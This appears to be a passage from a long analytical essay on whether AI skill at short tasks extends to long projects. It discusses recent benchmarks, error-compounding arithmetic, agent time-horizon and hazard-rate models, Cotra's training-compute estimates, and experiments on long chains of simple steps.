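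The networks in such studies typically chose from a fixed list of labels, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Current multimodal models, language models that also accept pictures or video, can describe a scene in their own words and answer questions about it. Naming the main object in a photograph is therefore no longer much of a test for the best systems. Researchers now ask them to count objects, follow a path through a picture, or work out what somebody is about to do.

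### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct recent test of the premise is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published on November 24, 2026. They wrote 544 questions that people should find easy and gave them to 18 models. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the questions combine a picture with text and the other 228 use only text.

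The questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of one problem. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as passed only if the model got all four versions right on repeated attempts. By this standard, the same five models averaged about 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

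A drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it may seem, because the lower figure requires all 16 answers to be right (four attempts at each of four versions). If a model's mistakes were scattered at random, 97% accuracy on single answers would give it only a 61% chance of getting all 16 right. The top models did much better than that, so they must be reliable on most families of problems and make their mistakes mainly on a few.

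Weaker models were much less consistent. Kelly and colleagues picked 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success in repeated attempts was enough. When they had to succeed every time, they scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. In Firestone's terms, this looks like a failure of performance in systems that have the competence, though that reading is a little generous because a model can succeed once by luck. Four independent random guesses at a number from one to five will include the right answer 59% of the time.

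Visual perception mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 58% of the questions include pictures, so picture questions produced at least about twice as many errors per question as text questions.

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often control its length. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model that misreads a picture at the start reasons from wrong facts, and further reasoning doesn't correct them.

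### How the choice of questions shapes the score

Kelly and colleagues chose the exam's easy questions partly because AI models got them wrong, so the questions aren't a random sample. They used social media posts in which people shared elementary mistakes by AI models to decide which skills to test, then wrote new questions for each skill. In May and June 2026 they put every candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also required that the question be easy to explain, that ordinary people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

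This selection lowers the scores. The best models presumably do better than 96% to 98% on easy questions in general, including all those that the five models never got wrong. But the filter also admits questions that the models rarely get wrong. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 96% of the time, 20 answers will still include at least one error more often than not. The exam therefore mixes real blind spots with occasional slips, and requiring perfect consistency penalises both.

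People would also look careless on an exam made this way. If researchers asked five adults thousands of simple questions, four times each, and kept only the questions that somebody got wrong at least once, adults taking the resulting exam would miscount mugs and skip letters too. Kelly and colleagues describe their tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, a much lower standard than getting every version right every time. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", a bias in which researchers judge a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

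The selection also makes progress harder to track. The five models that Kelly and colleagues used as a filter included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have since had several successors. Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. If each version consists of questions that the latest models get wrong, scores could stay the same for years while the models improve.

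An employer therefore can't use the exam to predict how often a model will fail at ordinary quick tasks. The exam is better evidence of which kinds of quick task remain hard, though this also depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers chose to include.

### Judgements made at a glance

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger gap. Its test has 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, and each answer depends on something the picture implies but doesn't show. The questions include whether a car would fit between two parked cars and why a person has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 53.6%, and most scored below 40%.

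| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before, what caused it, what comes next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Physical and spatial judgement | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| What people intend, believe or expect of one another | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Patterns and other things a scene implies | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All questions | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% |

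Guo and colleagues selected questions by whether people agreed on the answers, whereas Google's exam selected them using the models' mistakes. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of reviewers kept only the 15% on which everyone agreed about the answer. This procedure favours people because it removes the questions on which human intuitions differ, and it partly accounts for the human score of 93.1%. It can hardly explain the whole gap of nearly 40 points, though, since people's agreement on an answer doesn't make the question harder for a machine.

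The results on questions about social life need more caution, because these questions ask about the feelings and motives of strangers, and the right answer is whatever the annotators agreed on. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that annotators from similar backgrounds may share assumptions that other people don't, so they treat these scores as agreement with the annotators. The models also did badly when asked whether a car fits a parking space, where the answer doesn't depend on such assumptions.

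Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction someone was facing. Another 41% came from failing to infer something out of sight, and 5% from faulty logic. More reasoning generally raised scores but sometimes lowered them. On questions about what had happened earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points lower at its second-highest reasoning setting than at the setting just below it.

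Letting models examine the pictures with tools helped more. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% when it answered directly and 51.3% when it worked as an agent in Anthropic's Claude Code program. The agent took a median of 72 steps per task, whereas a person sees the answer in a moment. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, scored 59.3%.

The tool experiment comes close to what Firestone recommended, since people can look at a picture as often as they like. Across the four agents tested, errors from overlooking an important clue fell from 154 to 110, so in those cases the models could use the clue once they detected it. Errors from confusing overlap in a flat image with real alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101, so the models seem to lack an ability here that a better look doesn't provide.

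These scores change as new models are released. On the full test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best on Google's exam, came out too late to be included in this test.

### What "given enough data" concedes

The premise is that AI can match people on short tasks "given enough data", and for language that amount is far more than a person encounters. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. Developers commonly train large language models on more than ten trillion, over 45,000 times as many. Looking at all 200 million of Baidu's face images, at one a second for 16 hours a day, would take a person nine and a half years, but people learn to recognise a new colleague after a meeting or two.

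Counting words leaves out most of what a person learns from. A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, nearly all of them filled with sights, sounds and the results of their own actions. Evolution has also shaped the brain they learn with. It isn't obvious how to convert any of this into words, so the ratio of 45,000 compares only reading and listening. But the ratio does show that a language model's fluency is weak evidence of how fast it learns, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

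The phrase also makes the premise hard to refute, because whenever a model fails, defenders of the premise can reply that the model needed more examples. The premise is a real prediction only if somebody could collect those examples. This is harder for some quick tasks than for others, since a judgement that takes a person one second can take far longer to turn into a reliable training example. Ng's labellers could sort one photograph a second, but in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* annotators had to find a suitable scene, write a question and spell out what a correct answer must contain, and reviewers then rejected 85% of the results.

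Training on more data can also make a test score less informative, for the reason Chollet gave. A model trained on thousands of questions about neon signs might read the signs well without being any better at pictures in general. Google has kept 432 of its 544 questions private, which prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on similar questions.

### Where the premise holds

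The premise is close to true for short tasks in text. The best models correctly answer nearly all easy written questions, even ones researchers chose because they had caused errors, and extra reasoning removes some of the remaining mistakes. People make slips on such questions too. The premise also holds fairly well for recognising ordinary objects. It currently fails for many judgements about space, movement and people's intentions, although scores on these are rising quickly.

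Ng's examples fall on both sides of this line. Finding abusive posts is a text task, but watching security video for suspicious behaviour means judging people's intentions from a silent clip. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% on questions of this kind, while people scored 89.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Ng, who had in mind a separate system trained on labelled examples of one narrow job. Such a system might do well at spotting somebody climbing a fence. But a general model that is supposed to match people on most short tasks has to understand the scene without that training, and in late 2026 judging a scene at a glance, as an attentive guard does, is still one of the harder things to automate.

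## Theory of how short-task skill could extend to long tasks

In late 2026 the best models correctly answered about 97% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try. A project such as the tennis club's website contains thousands of steps that are no harder than those questions. Skill at such steps could carry over to the whole project through composition or transfer, and simple mathematics helps to work out what each would require.

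### How small errors add up

Suppose that a task has *n* steps and that a system gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds on the next, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

*chance of success = p<sup>n</sup>*

To find the longest chain that the system finishes half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

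*n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)*

Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives the longest chain that it finishes nine times in ten.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 23 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

If errors are independent and any error ends the task, the number of steps a highly accurate system can finish half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. A system that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore finish chains ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would look trivial on a test of short questions, but it raises that length from 69 steps to 693. A system with 97% accuracy would finish a 100-step task only about one time in 20.

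The same arithmetic applies to people. Six weeks of work at 40 hours a week is 240 hours, or 86,400 steps of ten seconds each. A developer who never recovered from a mistake would have to make fewer than one in about 125,000 steps to finish half of such projects. Programmers mistype and misremember far more often than that, so they must finish projects by noticing and repairing their mistakes. A system that matched people's accuracy on separate short tasks would also need to match them at repairs to do as well on long projects. The composition claim could still hold, because many repairs are themselves short tasks, such as rereading a line or running a test.

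### LeCun's argument that errors compound

In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) argued that language models which write one token at a time are "doomed". He reasoned that if each new token has probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. He pictured all possible texts as a branching tree in which the correct answers occupy a small part, and a model that strays from that part never returns. He wrote that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

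If the chance of an error at each token, *e*, is one in a thousand and any error ruins the answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never is. But models that reason before they answer can write far more than 10,000 tokens and still get hard problems right. To be right half the time after 50,000 tokens, a model could make no more than about one such error every 72,000 tokens. Either models very rarely get a token wrong, or most of their errors don't ruin the answer.

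Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra in LeCun's argument but questions its assumptions that errors are independent and that no system can recover from them. Many systems now use a verifier, a program that checks the model's output. Miranda argues that if a formula that allows for recovery fits these systems' results better than LeCun's formula, then LeCun's argument is wrong about the systems people use. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption. Fridman asked him whether training might pull a model back towards the truth after a mistake.

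A model can, for example, multiply two numbers wrongly, notice that the result is too small, and multiply them again. The wrong product stays in the text, but the final answer is right. LeCun's formula could still hold if *e* counted only the mistakes that a model never repairs. Researchers could not then measure *e* by testing the model on short tasks, because it would also depend on how well the model recovers.

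The formula also assumes that an error is equally likely at every token. Most tokens are easy, such as the second half of a long word, and a few involve decisions, such as which method to use in a proof. An answer that is ten times as long may have only twice as many of these decisions. LeCun's argument correctly implies that a system that can't recover from errors will fail at long tasks unless its error rate is tiny, but it doesn't establish that language models can't recover.

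### Catching mistakes by trying again

Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right. If it never repairs its mistakes, it finishes a 69-step task half the time. If it repairs 90% of them before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and it finishes a 693-step task half the time. Cutting the original error rate tenfold would have the same effect.

Even without a reliable test for mistakes, the system can try each step three times and take the majority answer. If the tries are independent and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

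*p<sup>3</sup> + 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) = 0.9703 + 0.0294 = 0.9997*

With that accuracy, the system completes a chain of about 2,300 steps half the time. By doing three times as much work as before, it completes a chain 34 times as long. With five tries per step, the chain grows to about 70,000 steps, close to the number in the six-week project.

This is a strong argument for the composition claim because it requires the system to be skilled only at single steps. However, somebody must divide the work into those steps, and it must be possible to tell whether answers agree. A majority vote can settle the answer to a sum, but it can't choose between three sensible designs for a booking database, which will differ in dozens of ways.

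### When the same mistake comes back

Voting helps only when the tries fail on different steps. Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right, but half of its mistakes come from misunderstandings that make it fail the same steps every time. A majority vote over three tries per step removes almost all the random mistakes but none of the repeated ones. The length of chain the system can finish about half the time grows from 69 steps to about 136, and even a thousand tries per step could not raise it above 138.

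Voting can lower accuracy on difficult steps. If a model succeeds at a step 20% of the time, the majority of three independent tries is right about 10% of the time.

AI agents often get the same result each time they attempt a task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has run many agents on the same tasks several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases an agent either succeeded on every try or failed on every try. They would have expected about 60% if the tries had been independent. The data cover whole tasks, not single steps, so they can't show how much voting would help within a task. But an agent that has failed at a task once is more likely to fail again than the simple formula implies.

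Design mistakes in the tennis club's database are particularly hard to catch. Three copies of one model would probably choose similar designs for similar reasons, and every test would pass until the club asked for bookings that repeat each Tuesday. A check helps here only if it comes from a source that doesn't overlook the same things as the model, such as a person who knows how clubs take bookings.

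### A half-life for AI agents

Few real tasks come with a list of steps, which makes the chain formula hard to apply to them. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoided this problem by counting minutes of human work instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used METR's results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. He proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task, an assumption known as a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Writing this as *T*<sub>50</sub>, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

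*chance of success = 0.5<sup>t ÷ T<sub>50</sub></sup>*

This is the chain formula without the division into steps. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by 40 one-minute tasks. The formula also explains why a system that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

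From an agent's half-life one can predict the length of task that it completes at any other rate. For 80% the calculation is

*T<sub>80</sub> ÷ T<sub>50</sub> = ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.322*

The predicted 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the predicted 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord checked the prediction against METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which gave a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noisy data.

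The rule was less accurate for GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the model's 50% horizon at 137 minutes. Under the rule, its 80% horizon should then be 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was about 25. So GPT-5 was less reliable on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies.

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from a smooth curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures, so the gap between Ord's prediction and METR's figure depends partly on the fit. Zhao fitted the same type of curve to tasks that GPT-5 had tried at least twice, with different weights, and got a steeper slope. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about 29% of the 50% horizon, much closer to Ord's 32% than to METR's 18%.

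People's success also fell more slowly than the rule predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would mean completing about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the human results mix people of different ability, and the strongest people could account for most of the success on long tasks.

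### Failure rates that rise or fall

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the risk of failure change during a task. It is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

*chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ λ)<sup>κ</sup>)*

Here λ sets the timescale and κ describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. If κ is 1, the risk is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the agent gets further into the task, and if κ is above 1, it rises.

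Hamilton found κ values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind because of these results. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant half-life, and gave a typical κ of about 0.6.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to very short and very long tasks. The table applies three curves to GPT-5, all with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes:

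| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull with κ of 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 23% |
| METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

The predictions for 99% reliability range from seven seconds to two minutes, and researchers can't tell from the available data which is best. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. He estimated that researchers would need results from more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000. Ord called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Long chains need steps that almost never fail, so the composition claim depends on the part of the curve that researchers know least about.

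If the risk of failure really does fall during a task, long projects become more feasible. Hamilton took it as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, but the same pattern can appear when no agent improves. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. An agent would complete 75% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute tasks. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 minutes barely lowers the success rate because the agent was already failing nearly all the hard tasks at 100 minutes. The overall risk of failure therefore appears to drop sharply, even though it is constant within each task.

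Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved it for any METR-type curve that is not too steep. A mixture of tasks with constant risks can produce such a curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising risks. A curve of success against task length therefore can't show whether agents become more or less reliable during a task.

Zhao tried to find out using repeated attempts, which give some information about how much tasks differ in difficulty. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, including GPT-5, the results pointed to a risk of failure that rises during a task. The evidence was weaker in the newer data, and it vanished when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising risk and advises companies to plan for shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would allow.

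Zhao's estimates also rest on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. This proved false when Zhao tested it on two open models, which both got the same steps wrong more often when those steps belonged to a longer task. The *p* in the chain formula therefore falls as the chain gets longer, so tests of separate short tasks overstate how well the system will do the same steps inside a project.

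### Cotra's estimate of what training would cost

A system that can't build a long project out of steps it already knows might still learn to do long projects through training. In Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power that could take. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she took to mean AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She counted computing power in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer, and used this formula:

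*training FLOP = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", a second of work at human speed. *P* is the number of weights in the model. *K* and α are constants that she estimated from earlier systems, and *KP<sup>α</sup>* is the number of training examples the model needs. *H* is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

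A model that predicts the next word can be scored after every word, so its effective horizon is about a second. If a model writes a novel and receives one grade at the end, the horizon may be as long as the whole novel. The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra thought the system's excellent short-term tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

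She illustrated the cost with a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, assuming each example takes an hour of play. A model with three billion weights would need, by the formula, about 65 billion hours of play and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. If each example took only a minute, the cost would be about $3 million.

For transformative AI, Cotra considered three ranges of horizon, based on a model somewhat larger than the human brain:

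| Case | Range of effective horizon | Middle of the range | Typical training FLOP | Probability she gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 35% to other ways of making the estimate and to the chance that none of them would work. The long case needs ten million times the computing power of the short one, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

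She took long horizons seriously because she thought transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

### Why long horizons might not be necessary

Cotra also gave several reasons why developers might manage with shorter horizons. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers could also apply the composition claim to training, by having a model learn short steps of reasoning, combine them into a long argument, and then learn to reach the same conclusion directly. Some short skills may also extend naturally, as when a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than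 any it has practised on.

Skills with slow feedback may also be simple to learn. Cotra imagined a robot that earns a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 moments. Walking is complicated, but the robot gets quick feedback as it learns. Feedback on whether it kept going left takes far longer to arrive, but that skill is so simple that a few examples might be enough to learn it. If a six-week project mostly requires skills like walking, and only a little like keeping to a direction, the average horizon will be short.

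To show how much depends on transfer, Cotra considered training that mixes horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the training goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The effective horizon of the mixture is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, meaning short practice is nearly sufficient, whereas it is 4.4 years if the share is 20%, meaning long practice dominates. Cotra at first leaned towards the view that long practice dominates, but ended up very unsure.

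Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, was much more confident. In a 2023 discussion of Ngo's t-AGI proposal, he guessed that training AGI with 2020 methods would take about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. He put the estimate of Cotra and others who disagreed with him at around 10<sup>36</sup>, ten million times as much. He attributed the gap to their belief that systems would need a lot of training on long tasks. He expected that developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. Once AI was really good at all tasks that take a person 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour, he thought it would quickly generalise to much longer tasks.

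Cotra's short case already allowed for much of this, so she and Kokotajlo disagreed more about probabilities than about what was possible. Still, Kokotajlo's figure was a hundredth of the typical value for even her short case.

### What developers did next

Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, which gives it feedback at every token. They then train it on scored tasks with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. When the score depends only on the final result, the model may take hundreds of actions before it gets any feedback, so the effective horizon of this second stage can be long.

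In 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that training was perhaps 90% text prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Short tasks dominate because they take few resources and are easy to grade. A billion attempts at a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours of play, so no developer can train a model on long games the way it trains one on words.

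That order of training is close to what Kokotajlo had described, and it supports a moderate version of the transfer claim. Agents can now complete software tasks that take people hours, and they can't have learned this from billions of long attempts, so training on short tasks must have given them much of what they needed. But progress on long tasks seems to have sped up when developers added longer tasks to training. The AI Futures Project quotes METR's suggestion that reinforcement learning based on final results could explain the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. METR also warned that the gain might be a one-time boost.

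The timing doesn't prove that practice on long tasks caused the improvement. Developers also began letting models reason at length before answering, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* connects the 2024 jump to that change. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included long tasks.

Kokotajlo thought that about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, used with the methods of 2020, would be enough for AGI, and the growth in computing power so far favours his estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the most advanced model of 2020 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Since then, the computing power behind leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better methods have made each operation about three times as useful every year. After six years at those rates, a leading model would use roughly 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, equivalent to about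 10<sup>29</sup> with the methods of 2020. But world economic growth has not sped up tenfold, so Kokotajlo's estimate may still prove too low by Cotra's standard for transformative AI.

Cotra's forecast was centred on the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters, but the horizon was probably not her main mistake. An Astral Codex Ten post attributes most of the error to her assumption that better methods would make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The same post says that her short case is ruled out, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has not become AGI. But the horizon in her short case is how soon a model gets feedback in training, not how long a task takes a person. A model trained with quick feedback might still learn to do tasks that last for days.

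The AI Futures Project expects progress to get easier as tasks get longer. People handle large projects with a set of general skills, such as planning, keeping records, and working out what they need to learn next. A system that has these skills for one-year projects may need few new ones for ten-year projects, whereas going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires many. If that is right, training on moderately long tasks could be enough to prepare a model for projects that take decades.

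The part of Cotra's argument about learning is the hardest to test. Developers can let a model practise on long software projects because a program can check the result. Scoring how well a model learns an unfamiliar trade over a year is much harder, and even one attempt at human speed would take the whole year. Success at long software tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether short training can produce a system that learns on the job as people do.

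## Experiments on long chains of short steps

Researchers can test the chain formula's assumption that accuracy stays the same at every step by choosing a step that a model nearly always gets right and having the model repeat it in longer and longer chains.

### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that tests only what they call execution, which means carrying out steps that somebody has already decided on. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model has nothing to plan because the experimenters choose the words, and it needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary is in its input.

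They began with seven models of between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, and told them to give each total without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the single step was easy for nearly all of them.

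Accuracy on each new addition also fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues gave credit for adding the right number to a wrong earlier total. The cause could be the growing length of the input or the model's own earlier mistakes, which the input now contained. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models, with over 200 billion weights, were still nearly perfect when all the invented answers were right, but they made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers grew. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong totals is another wrong total.

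Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because the model has no mistakes to copy until it makes one. It does matter for work like the tennis club's website, which a developer finishes by fixing errors, because a model with this weakness would be least reliable just after a mistake.

Letting the models reason before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of all wrong answers as after all correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue a pattern, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns helped by making each turn nearly independent of the previous ones. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason. Telling them to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

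Reasoning also made a large difference when Sinha and colleagues gave a model all the words at once. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. The table gives the longest list that each of four reasoning models from 2025 summed correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column applies the chain formula to those lengths.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
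|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

All four would have scored above 99.8% on single additions, but the gap between them on long lists is 18-fold.

The models that answered without reasoning could do a single addition but failed at a chain of them, which counts against the composition claim. But models went hundreds of steps further when they wrote down intermediate results, which is a general habit rather than a special skill for long sums. A sum is also an easy kind of chain, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues say doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

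### Apple's puzzles

Three months earlier, researchers at Apple had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

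On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as models that reasoned at length, and sometimes better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues added to the input a step-by-step method for solving two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same size.

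Small, steady errors could produce much of the collapse, even though it looks like the sudden loss of an ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, in 18.2% of attempts. By the chain formula, that corresponds to 99.3% accuracy on each move. A model with that accuracy would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, its success rate would appear to drop suddenly.

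The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen and Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which Lawsen credits with most of the writing. It argues that the experiment mistook a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. The models had to write out every move, and the largest puzzles needed more moves than would fit in an answer. Some of the puzzles were also impossible. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so a model that failed to solve it had not made a mistake.

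In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They replied that the remaining failures came far too early for the output limit to be the cause. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The output limit is therefore a good explanation for failures on the largest puzzles, but not on the smaller ones where the models first began to fail.

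The two sides also disagree about why giving the models the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models are bad at following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues answered that the models evidently knew the method already, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and that they failed at execution. For the Tower of Hanoi, the second explanation seems better, which makes the failure less interesting because execution has improved quickly.

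Neither reading explains the result on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, breaking a rule after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. Whatever the reason, the model couldn't find the right moves, so making fewer errors in carrying out known moves would not have helped.

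### A million moves without a mistake

Later in 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant solved a much longer version of the Tower of Hanoi with a weaker large language model (LLM). *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that correctly made all 1,048,575 moves required for 20 disks. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

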